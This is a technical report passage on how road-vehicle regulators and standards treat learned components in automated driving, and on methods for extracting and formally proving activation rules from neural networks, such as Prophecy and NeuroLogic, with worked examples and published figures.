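The documentation rules mention machine learning only once, where they require a manufacturer to document the data processing if its algorithms keep learning in use. This requirement doesn't cover the usual case, in which engineers freeze the network before sale. A UN description of automotive AI, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out incremental training in the field for regulated safety systems. A retrained network is a new version that needs new verification and assessment before the manufacturer can send it to vehicles.

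One performance requirement is that the ADS may not weigh people by their personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. This is very hard to check from the outside. An assessor could read a hand-written planner's code and confirm that age is not a variable, but a learned planner might have learned to use a cue that correlates with age, such as height, without anyone intending it. Evidence about which features influence the planner's choices would be directly relevant to this requirement, although the regulation does not specify that kind of evidence.

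Physical tests have a related weakness. The authority must conduct or witness several, including one where a pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 km/h, in some runs near a ball or a shopping bag. Testers may use soft dummies instead of people if the dummies have the right characteristics for the sensors. Suppose developers trained a network partly on test-track footage, and it learned to respond to the dummy's stiff posture. It would pass every run by detecting a posture that a child on a street doesn't have. The regulation also requires on-road tests, which might expose this, but it doesn't require those tests to include people stepping out in front of the vehicle.

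Assessors carry out spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has put it into practice. They must be competent in two industry standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and able to make the link to cybersecurity, but they are not required to be competent in machine learning. A manufacturer that wants to use activation rules should therefore expect to explain basic concepts, such as what a neuron is, before explaining what a rule proves.

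Such rules would fit most naturally into the hazard analysis, which the manufacturer keeps on its own premises. The manufacturer must let inspectors see the analysis and must keep it for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. It can therefore show an authority how its network behaves internally without handing over the weights.

### What the vehicle records

The same regulation lists 17 kinds of event that an ADS must record, including collisions, system failures, the start of emergency operation and requests to a remote operator. Each entry contains the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring an explanation for a single decision.

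The reason may be quite shallow. "Obstacle ahead" would seem to satisfy the wording for an emergency stop, even if the obstacle was a shadow. To find out why the network made that mistake, investigators would need the camera pictures, which are not on the regulation's list of data elements. The regulation recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps over six months, or about 14 a day, which is enough to log events but not to replay them.

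The UN rules may give investigators more data. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises UN guidance on data storage for automated driving, which covers events such as leaving the operational design domain (ODD) and falling back to a safe state. The guidance also calls for a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a collision. Investigators could use this record to recalculate the network's activations only if "sensor information" in practice includes the raw images, because a list of detected objects shows only what the network concluded.

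In an end-to-end system, one large learned model turns sensor data into signals for steering, braking and acceleration without producing a list of objects. A recorder designed to store what the vehicle detected separately from what it decided therefore has no obvious intermediate data to record. The European Commission submitted a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems in March 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29 Regulatory Project*). Activations from the middle of the model could be stored instead, but they would be useful only if engineers could interpret them.

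### The safety case in the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 rely heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type-approval authority reviews the case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor may review it under the GTR, depending on the country.

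GRVA approved the drafts in January 2026, after roughly ten years of work on the GTR (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Manufacturers must also report critical and significant occurrences after sale (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

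A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its vehicle can identify when its pedestrian detector has become unreliable. The argument could be that a monitor checks for internal conditions under which the detector tends to fail, and the evidence could be the monitor's precision and recall on images not used to build it. An activation rule could define those conditions. But the manufacturer could also support the claim with a second sensor, and the structure of a safety case gives no reason to prefer evidence from inside the network.

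Test coverage also means something different here than in aviation software. Foretellix, which has a commercial interest in testing, describes it in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* as how completely the test scenarios represent the conditions inside the ODD. This measure doesn't depend on the program's structure, so it avoids the problem that structural coverage has with neural networks. But it gives no assurance that two vehicles that behave alike in every tested scenario do so for the same reasons.

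A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs identifies several gaps in the UN Regulation as it applies to end-to-end models. For example, the Regulation has no explicit requirements for the quality of training data. And if a learned program decides whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, someone needs independent evidence that this program works. An alarm built from activation rules needs the same kind of evidence, because the rules come from data and can be wrong.

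Driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for the driving, faces a similar difficulty under UN Regulation No. 171. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) report in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end systems cannot fully meet the current rules. They point to Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technologies. An applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety, supported by test results. A model too opaque for the ordinary rules can therefore still reach the market, and the exemption does not generally require a good explanation of its inner workings.

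### UN guidance on AI

In November 2024, the British Department for Transport noted in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* that several UN Regulations, including those on brakes and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but that UNECE had no framework for assessing AI inside such systems. The UK and Germany then proposed a working group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they argued that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles with safety-critical AI features, while approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed those features.

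WP.29 adopted general guidance on AI in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it recommends that companies validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. These principles are sensible but give an assessor little help in judging an explanation.

The AI working group that WP.29 set up in March 2025 has catalogued 23 risks, including "blackbox behaviour", data poisoning, shifts in the data and insufficient test coverage. For each risk, the catalogue lists standards and frameworks that might help manage it, among them ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later version, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds insufficient documentation and traceability as a risk to the whole system.

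So the UN group treats opacity as a hazard for manufacturers to manage. This is weaker than an objective to explain the model, because a manufacturer could instead manage the hazard with redundancy or a restricted ODD. The document is also meant as a reference rather than a rule, so any binding requirements would have to come later. The group plans to submit a formal version in June 2027, according to its meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also notes that a separate group is to draft at least two rounds of amendments to the new automated-driving rules, with final proposals due by January 2029.

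### The United States and Great Britain

In the US, manufacturers self-certify their vehicles. They need no federal approval before selling a vehicle that meets the federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after vehicles are on sale. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it can open a defect investigation, demand documents and press for a recall. A company may therefore not have to explain its network to the government until after someone has been hurt.

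NHTSA's automated-vehicle framework of April 2025 made safety, fewer regulatory barriers and commercial deployment its policy priorities, but it set no technical requirements for explaining a learned component. The agency's earlier guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), encourages companies to document how they test and validate their systems and to record data for reconstructing crashes. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignored it would face questions in an investigation.

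In Great Britain, a self-driving vehicle needs authorisation as well as type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

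The Act makes it an offence, in certain circumstances, for that company to give false or misleading safety information or to withhold safety information. A company could therefore commit an offence by telling the authority that its network follows lane markings when its own analysis showed that the network relied on kerbs. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. These inspectors are the most likely audience in Britain for a detailed account of what a network did.

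### The voluntary standards

The standards below are not law, but they affect what authorities expect. For example, the EU requires assessors to know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so manufacturers will get questions that draw on both.

ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases where every part works as built but the network still gives a wrong output, for example because of a shadow. ISO 26262 does not count such an error as a malfunction. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as the aircraft's own shadow in TaxiNet's case. The Commission's definition of operational safety follows the same idea and includes shadows and sunlight among its examples.

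ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Hazardous scenarios that nobody knows about are the hardest to reduce. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, link this difficulty to complexity, which grows as automated systems that use AI operate in an open environment. This complexity leaves uncertainty in the safety argument. Explanation methods could help by finding a rule that groups together pictures on which a network fails. Engineers who look at the group may recognise a condition they had not thought to test.

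ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives the specification's scope as undesired vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. A trained model counts as an AI element, whereas a "unit" in EU law can be a larger part of the system.

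Evidence from inside a network helps with some of these errors more than others. An output insufficiency is a poor answer from the trained model, such as missing a pedestrian in low sun. An activation rule can describe the internal state in which this tends to happen. A systematic error might be a program that swaps the red and blue channels of every picture. Unusual activations could reveal it, but a simple check of the input would do so more easily. A random hardware error might flip one bit in a stored weight, and a rule proved for the original weights may then no longer hold.

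ISO/PAS 8800 covers an AI system from its safety requirements and training data to its verification and monitoring in use. The results go into an assurance argument, the AI part of the vehicle's safety case. An explanation belongs in that argument only if it supports a particular claim. For a claim about all pedestrians, a rule whose precision was measured on thousands of new pictures is stronger support than a heat map, if the pictures resemble those the vehicle will meet.

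UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment of the case. It does not set a minimum performance or prescribe a design. The UN working group on AI has both ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 on its reading list, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A company that uses UL 4600 in the United States would thus have much of the structure it needs for the UN rules, although the approval authority would still judge the content.

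### Railways

Rail authorities have worked with safety cases for decades. The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for electronic signalling systems, and independent assessors examine the safety case before a system enters service. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, used a driverless regional train to study how AI-based obstacle detection could fit into such a process. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU research project coordinated by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, worked on explainable deep learning for safety-critical systems, with case studies from rail, cars and space. Neither project's methods bind the authorities.

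Explaining perception is particularly hard for trains because they need so much distance to stop. A train braking from 120 km/h at 0.8 metres per second squared travels about 700 metres. At that range, a standing adult is only about five pixels tall in a camera image that is 1,000 pixels high and covers 30 degrees. A heat map could show that the network responded to those five pixels, but it could hardly show whether the network had recognised a person or just a dark vertical mark. For such distant objects, a count of how often an activation rule holds would be more informative than a heat map.

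### How the demands differ from aviation's

An aviation applicant has to identify everyone who needs a development explanation and choose methods that meet their needs. A car maker in the EU mainly has to satisfy an approval authority and its technical service, whose assessors may sample the evidence rather than review it all. In the United States, a car maker has to satisfy its own engineers and lawyers until NHTSA opens an investigation.

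The timing also differs. EASA wants the explanation methods settled before approval, with recordings to support later analysis. Road regulators also examine documents before approval where the law provides for it, but the new UN rules rely heavily on what happens after sale. Part of the reason may be that road vehicles accumulate evidence faster relative to their safety target. The EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. Showing this at 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for 1,500 vehicles each running ten hours a day. The corresponding figure for a catastrophic failure in a transport aircraft is three billion hours.

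Aviation guidance lists explanation as a task but leaves the standard of proof open. Road rules set a standard, usually the safety of a careful human driver, without specifying what role explanation should play in meeting it. An applicant could use the same activation rule in both settings. It would help show EASA how the model produces its outputs, but for a road authority it would have to make some claim about the vehicle's safety more believable than tests or a spare sensor already do.

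Car makers also usually update their software more often than aircraft manufacturers do, so any evidence tied to particular weights goes out of date sooner. The EU regulation requires a software identification number for the approved system, but it is unsettled what this number covers for learned models. One question in the document on end-to-end systems that GlobalAutoRegs summarises is what the number should identify when the weights, the calibration or the dataset changes. For activation rules, the number would have to change with every new set of weights, because otherwise an assessor could not tell which network the rules describe.

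## Extracting rules from a network's activations

A network has far too many combinations of on and off neurons to try them all. Practical methods for extracting activation rules therefore start from the combinations that real inputs produce and look for those that occur with a particular output.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues introduced one such method in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It later became Prophecy, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe the tool in *Prophecy* (2025).

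### The form of a rule

Let F(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let Fₗ(x) be the list of activations at layer l. An activation rule has the form

for every input x: σ(Fₗ(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

Here σ is the precondition, P is the postcondition and the arrow means "implies". In the on/off form, σ lists some of the layer's neurons and requires each to be on or off. In the threshold form, σ compares the value of each listed neuron with its own threshold, as in "neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 7 is at most 3.86". Neurons not listed in σ may have any value.

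This is a very strong claim because it covers every input. A program that learns from data can only propose rules that might satisfy it, and someone still has to prove or test them.

### From recorded activations to rules

Prophecy's procedure has six steps:

1. The engineer chooses an output property, such as "the network answers 5", and a layer, usually a dense one near the output.
2. The tool runs the network on a dataset and records the layer's activations for each input, either as numbers or only as on and off.
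3. It labels each input by whether the output has the property.
4. It trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the activations.
5. It keeps the paths through the tree that end in pure leaves and discards the others.
6. It measures how often the resulting rules hold on data that it did not use in the earlier steps.

A decision tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no tests. Here each test concerns one neuron, for example whether neuron 7 is on. The training program picks the test that best separates the labels, splits the examples by it, and repeats this within each group. A group that it doesn't split further is a leaf, and a leaf is pure if all its examples have the same label. The test results along the path from the top of the tree to a pure leaf, joined by "and", become the precondition of a rule.

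Prophecy keeps only pure leaves, so every rule, even a useless one, has 100% precision on the data that produced it. A rule's precision should therefore be measured on held-out data.

The 2019 paper also describes a way to extract rules with a solver, a program that either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or looks for a counterexample. The method starts with the on/off pattern of all neurons for a single input and drops conditions as long as the solver confirms that the output property still follows. The resulting rules describe inputs that the network processes in the same way from the first layer onward, and these may be very few. On a small network for handwritten digits, the two such rules for the digit 5 covered one and two training images, while the rules that Gopinath and colleagues listed for single layers of the same network covered between 3,075 and 5,333.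 Trees are also quick to train, taking an average of 45 seconds per layer for a network with 50 neurons per layer and 384,221 recorded inputs.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows what can go right and wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two neurons that compute these sums before applying ReLU:

N₁ = x₁ − x₂

N₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

Its two scores are A = 2·max(0, N₁) and B = max(0, N₂), and it answers with the letter that has the higher score. Suppose an engineer records five inputs:

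| Input (x₁, x₂) | N₁ | N₂ | Score A | Score B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4, on | −0.2, off | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4, on | −0.4, off | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6, on | 0.2, on | 1.2 | 0.2 | A |
| (1.0, 0.9) | 0.1, on | 0.9, on | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |
| (0.2, 0.9) | −0.7, off | 0.1, on | 0 | 0.1 | B |

The rule "N₁ on implies A" applies to four of these inputs and is right for three, so its precision is 75%. Adding a condition gives "N₁ on and N₂ off implies A", which applies to two inputs and is right for both. Its precision is 100%, its support is 2, and its recall is two out of three. No on/off rule can cover the third A input without a mistake, because (0.9, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.9) have the same pattern but different answers.

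The longer rule also holds for every other input, because score B is zero whenever N₂ is off and score A is above zero whenever N₁ is on.

However, a standard tree program wouldn't find this rule from these five inputs. It would test N₂ first, because the inputs with N₂ off form a pure group, and return the shorter rule "N₂ off implies A". The shorter rule covers the same two inputs with the same perfect precision, but it's false, because for the input (0.2, 0.5) both neurons are off and the scores tie at zero. The dataset contains no such input, so the program leaves out N₁.

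If the engineer records numbers instead of on and off, the program can find a rule that fits the data better. The rule "N₁ above 0.25 implies A" covers all three A inputs and neither of the others. The threshold is halfway between 0.1, the highest N₁ among the other inputs, and 0.4, the lowest among the A inputs. But this rule is also false, because the input (1.0, 0.7) has N₁ = 0.3 and scores higher for B (0.7) than for A (0.6). With a threshold of one third, the rule would be true for all inputs between 0 and 1 and would still cover all three A inputs, but the five inputs give no reason to choose one third over 0.25.

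### Three rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Their network has two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 32 neurons and a final layer of ten, one for each digit. They asked for rules under which the network answers with a particular digit and is right, and for rules under which it is wrong. They give three examples:

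| Output property | Layer | Conditions | Support | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly answers 2 | 32 neurons | 15 on/off | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly answers 5 | Final 10 neurons | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Answers wrongly | 32 neurons | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 2 covers fewer than one in five of the relevant images, so on its own it explains little of how the network recognises a 2. Low coverage doesn't make it a bad rule, because a tree can contain many rules for the same digit.

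The rule's precision is more worrying. All 917 training images that satisfied its conditions had the right label, but on held-out images the rule failed in 5.3% of cases. The training images were poor evidence because the program had added conditions until no exceptions were left among them. If an engineer had written the rule first and then tested it on 917 new images without a failure, they could be 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.33% of cases.

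The rule for wrong answers catches 30% of the network's mistakes, and one in five of the images it flags is a false alarm. These figures may be imprecise because they could come from a small sample. For example, the percentages would be the same if the rule had flagged 15 images and 12 of them were among 40 mistakes in total. The sample may have been larger, but rules about errors are generally based on little data, because an accurate network makes few errors to learn from.

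### Which layer to use

The rule for 5 has the best figures, but it reveals almost nothing about how the network arrived at its scores. Its conditions apply to the final layer, whose ten values are the network's scores for the ten digits. The score for 5 must be above 2,202.6, and each of the other nine scores has an upper limit. Eight of these limits are below 2,202.6, so any input that meets the conditions scores higher for 5 than for those eight digits. Only 9, with a limit of 2,664, could still score higher than 5. Since the network answers with the highest-scoring digit, the rule mostly restates how the network picks its answer.

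Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that rules from a layer too close to the output are "uninteresting". A reviewer can spot such rules by checking whether their conditions are about the output scores themselves.

In a layer close to the input, the network has not yet combined the features it has extracted, so the tree may need many narrow rules. The 2019 paper gives figures for a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This network has six hidden layers and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "weak left". For "clear of conflict", the first layer yielded 2,937 rules, the broadest covering 32,384 of the recorded inputs. The fifth layer yielded 834 rules, the broadest covering about 109,000 inputs. The number of rules doesn't fall steadily from layer to layer, since the third layer yielded the most, 3,923.

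Extracting rules from a later layer doesn't help much with outputs that are rare in the data. For "weak left", even the fifth layer produced 776 rules, none of which covered more than 120 inputs. That is too many rules for anyone to read, and each rests on little evidence.

Using a layer's rules as shortcuts can show whether the layer is late enough. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a larger digit network with eight hidden layers. Whenever a rule applied at the third layer, they took the answer from the rule and skipped the remaining layers. Using only rules at least 98% accurate on a validation set, they cut computing time by 22%, while accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. So for the images these rules covered, the third layer's activations were nearly always enough to determine the answer.

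### On/off or thresholds

On/off conditions are simple, and zero is a natural place to divide a neuron's values because ReLU changes its behaviour there. But these conditions discard a lot of information. In the two-neuron network, N₁ is on at both 0.1 and 0.6, but the answers differ. If on/off conditions are too coarse, the tree has many impure leaves, which Prophecy discards, so the remaining rules have low recall.

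Thresholds can separate such cases, but the program places them wherever there is a gap in the data. A large drop in precision from the training data to held-out data is the typical sign of overfitting. The precision of the rule for wrong answers on MNIST, which uses thresholds, fell from 100% to 80%. The precision of the on/off rule for 2 fell by less, so on/off rules can have this problem too. The two rules differ too much in support and output property to show which form is better.

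### Which output property to choose

Prophecy can label inputs by the network's answer, by whether the answer is right, or by both. The engineer supplies any other labels. A solver can in principle prove a rule for a property such as "the network answers 5", because that property depends only on the network. It can't do so for "the answer is right", which also depends on what the picture shows, and the network doesn't contain that information.

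Like taxiing networks, a network studied by Gopinath and colleagues estimates a number, in this case the noise of an aerofoil. They counted an output as correct if it was within 0.192 of the true value, which was the network's average error. They could extract rules for this property because the dataset contained the true values, but to prove such a rule they would have needed the true value for every possible input that satisfies it. They therefore replaced the property with a weaker one, which requires the output to stay within the range of outputs seen for the rule's training examples, widened by 0.192 at both ends. An output can be inside this range and still be wrong for its input.

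Precision can also be misleading if nearly all cases have the property. If a network is right for 98% of pictures, a rule that picks pictures at random will have about 98% precision for "the answer is right". An applicant should therefore report a rule's precision next to the share of all cases that have the property. If the two are about the same, the rule doesn't help predict the property.

### A trial on a vision-language model

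The choice of data can make the method fail even when the other choices are reasonable. Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. CLIP correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each of the 97 pictures it got wrong and for each of 400 it got right. Extracting the rules took 81 seconds.

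The test set had 149 pictures, of which CLIP had classified 100 correctly and 49 wrongly. Flagging pictures at random would therefore have a precision of about 67% for right answers and 33% for wrong answers. The best rule for right answers had a precision of 67% and a recall of 69%. The best rule for wrong answers had a precision of 36% and a recall of 8%. It flagged 11 pictures, four of which were errors, and this is too few to tell whether the rule does better than chance.

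Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic" behind the model's behaviour, but the test results don't support that. The rules probably failed because the tree had about 750 times as many activations to choose from as training pictures. With so many candidates, some neurons will separate right from wrong answers by chance.

The test set also contained far more errors than CLIP normally makes. The rule flagged 8% of the pictures CLIP got wrong and 7% of those it got right. At CLIP's accuracy on the full dataset, 98.12%, CLIP would have misclassified only about 2% of the flagged pictures. A test set with extra errors is useful for measuring recall, but the precision measured on it doesn't apply to normal operation.

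A second experiment used four labels instead of two: correctly classified cars, misclassified cars, and the same two for trucks. The rules for correctly classified cars and trucks now reached a precision of about 59%, well above each group's 34% share of the test set. But both car rules start with the same condition on one neuron, and both truck rules start with its opposite, which suggests that the tree mainly learned to tell cars from trucks. The rules for errors remained weak. They were correct for one of the five pictures flagged as misclassified cars and three of the seven flagged as misclassified trucks.

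### Combining several rules

Recall is low partly because each rule is considered alone. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) instead joins several rules from the same tree with "or". It builds on code from *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the tree procedure to features that people can name, so the rules' postconditions describe what a picture shows rather than the network's output.

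A picture can follow only one path through a tree, so no two rules from the same tree cover the same picture. The recall of the combined rules is therefore the sum of their individual recalls, but their precisions can't be added this way.

For one MNIST network, Formica and colleagues extracted rules for the ten digits and for four groups of digits, such as those with a straight line. The best single rule had an average test recall of 59.6% and a precision of 99.7%. Combining the ten broadest rules for each target raised recall to 85.3% and lowered precision only to 98.8%. But a single rule had about 20 conditions on average, a combination of ten had just under 200, and reaching 95% recall took about 780. At that length, the rules may still be useful to a computer, but a person can't read them as an explanation.

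Later rules in a combination tend to have less support and can be much less reliable than the first. In one case from medical imaging, adding nine rules to the first rule for a type of lymphoma raised test recall from 97.8% to 99.9% but lowered precision from 99.6% to 93.5%.

In the same experiments, the best single rules had an average recall of 54% for one network and 89% for another that classifies the same lymphoma images. An engineer choosing between two equally accurate networks could therefore extract rules from both and prefer the one that needs fewer.

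### Counting how often neurons are on

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, find rules without a tree by looking for a single pattern that most inputs of a class share. They count how often each neuron, in every layer, is on for training images of that class, then choose a number δ between 0.5 and 1. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it's on for at least a share δ of the images, and off if it's on for at most 1 − δ of them. It ignores all other neurons.

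In the two-neuron network, N₁ is on for all three A inputs and N₂ is on for one. With δ = 1, the pattern for A is just "N₁ on", which also fits a B input. With δ = 0.65, the pattern also requires N₂ to be off, because N₂ is off for two of the three A inputs. This gives the correct rule, "N₁ on and N₂ off". A lower δ makes the pattern stricter because more neurons qualify for it.

Geng and colleagues report how this works out for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Added up over the ten digits, their figures are:

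| δ | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A pattern with δ = 0.99 fits only 78% of images. Each neuron in the pattern may exclude up to 1% of the training images, and different neurons exclude different images, so the whole pattern can exclude much more than 1%. The best result was for the digit 1, where a single pattern covered 84% of its test images and matched no image of another digit.

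This is impressive next to the tree rule for the digit 2, which covered 18%, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the networks differ and a pattern can use every layer, including the last. Unlike the tree method, counting doesn't use images of other classes. Two classes can therefore have compatible patterns, so an engineer has to check for overlaps afterwards.

The method also relies on images of the same class producing similar activations. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues found no pattern with δ = 1. Pictures from an aircraft's camera vary in light, weather and pavement, so they are probably closer to these photographs than to handwritten digits, which are unusually uniform.

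Patterns found this way can contain many unnecessary neurons. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest pattern that still guarantees the class. Its basic algorithm checks every candidate with a solver, which is too slow for large networks. The paper therefore also describes statistical methods that estimate a small pattern first and use the solver only at the end.

### NeuroLogic

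NeuroLogic, a method that Geng, Xing and colleagues presented in *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), combines class patterns with thresholds. For each neuron in a chosen layer and each class, it searches for the threshold t with the highest purity:

purity(t) = share of the class's inputs at or above t + share of other inputs below t

A neuron that separates a class perfectly has a purity of 2, and one that doesn't distinguish it at all has a purity of 1. In the two-neuron network, N₁ has a purity of 2 for class A with a threshold of 0.25. If the threshold is just above zero, the purity is 1.5, because one of the two B inputs is also above it. Unlike simple counting, purity takes the other classes into account.

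For each class, the method keeps the neurons with the highest purity and checks which of them reach their thresholds for each training input. It then uses "or" to join all the combinations that occur in the class into one long rule, and a decision tree condenses that rule.

Many older methods work through the network layer by layer instead. They express each layer's neurons in terms of the layer before, then substitute one set of rules into the next until only the inputs are left. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) still derives rules between neighbouring layers, using a tree-learning program called C5.0. These rules can trace a decision back through the network, but their number may grow quickly. On MAGIC, one of four small benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used, a method called ECLAIRE produced an average of 392 alternatives in four minutes. NeuroLogic produced six, with an average of 3.6 conditions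 each, in 17 seconds.

On images, NeuroLogic's rules are much less compact. For an MNIST network with 256 neurons per layer, Geng and colleagues kept about 18 neurons per digit and found an average of 1,636 combinations for each digit, or one for every three or four training images. So many combinations are closer to a list of cases than to an explanation. The rules classified 89.4% of test images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network. For ResNet-50, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the researchers kept 15 neurons per class and found an average of 236 combinations. The rules were 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the network.

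NeuroLogic's main measure of success also differs from Prophecy's. NeuroLogic's rules are meant to imitate the whole network, so Geng and colleagues report fidelity, the share of all inputs for which the rules and the network give the same answer. A Prophecy rule applies only to inputs that satisfy its precondition, and its precision is measured only on those inputs. NeuroLogic's fidelity on MAGIC was 90.8%, so an engineer who presents its six short alternatives as an explanation has to add that the network gives a different answer for about one input in eleven.

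## Proving that an explanation holds

A rule learned by a decision tree from recorded activations is right for every recorded example. Proving the rule requires showing that it is also right for every other input that satisfies its precondition, including pictures nobody has taken yet. For a very small network, a few lines of algebra are enough.

The two-neuron network used earlier takes inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its neurons compute N₁ = x₁ − x₂ and N₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and its scores are A = 2·max(0, N₁) and B = max(0, N₂). The rule "N₁ on and N₂ off implies A" is true because A is positive when N₁ is on and B is zero when N₂ is off. This proof uses no data and holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy the precondition.

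The shorter rule "N₁ on implies A" is false because, for the input (1, 0.9), N₁ is on but A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.9. When both neurons are on, B scores at least as high as A if x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 1)/3. These inputs form a triangle that takes up one-sixth of the area where N₁ is on. If inputs are spread evenly, the rule's true precision is therefore about 83%, compared with 75% on the five recorded inputs.

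### How a solver finds a proof

To check a rule, a solver looks for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. If it proves that none exists, the rule is true.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU function. Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods for linear inequalities can check quickly. The rule "N₁ on and N₂ off" fixes both neurons, so there is one case to check. The rule "N₁ on" leaves N₂ open, so there are two. With n open neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, although good solvers can rule out many of them at once.

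Prophecy uses a solver called Marabou, which extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear problems, to handle functions such as ReLU. Geng and colleagues also use Marabou, and they use on/off conditions to settle some cases in advance. If a pattern requires a neuron to be on, they replace max(0, v) with v and add the condition that v is not negative. Each extra on/off condition therefore makes the proof easier, but the rule then covers fewer inputs.

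### Prophecy's procedure

For a given class, Prophecy takes the rule with the highest support and tries to prove it in up to four steps, as Gopinath and colleagues describe:

1. It collects the training examples that satisfy the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel among them. It does the same for each neuron in the rule's layer. These ranges form two boxes, one around the pictures and one around their activations.
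2. For each rival class, Marabou looks for an input inside both boxes that scores higher for the rival than for the rule's class. With ten digits, that makes nine queries. If Marabou rules out all nine, the proof is complete.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy keeps the unresolved rivals and shrinks the activation box to the values of a single example.
4. If that also fails, Prophecy shrinks the input box to the pixels of the same example.

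The fourth step always succeeds because the region now contains a single picture, which the network has already classified correctly. The third step is not much more informative. In a feed-forward network, each later layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so fixing a whole layer's activations also fixes the output. An assessor who reads that Prophecy proved a rule should ask at which step it did so, because only a proof over the full boxes is worth much.

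Gopinath and colleagues tried this on two of their MNIST rules. The solver Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 over the full boxes in 15 seconds. However, this rule mostly restates how the network picks its answer, so for eight of the nine other digits Marabou only had to compare two limits on the final scores.

The rule for the digit 2 is a better test, because its 15 on/off conditions apply to the layer of 32 neurons before the final scores. Marabou proved that, inside the full boxes, the network never scores any digit from 4 to 9 above the digit 2. It ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3 without finding a counterexample, so the proof is partial, but the rule may still hold for those digits. The whole process took 20 minutes.

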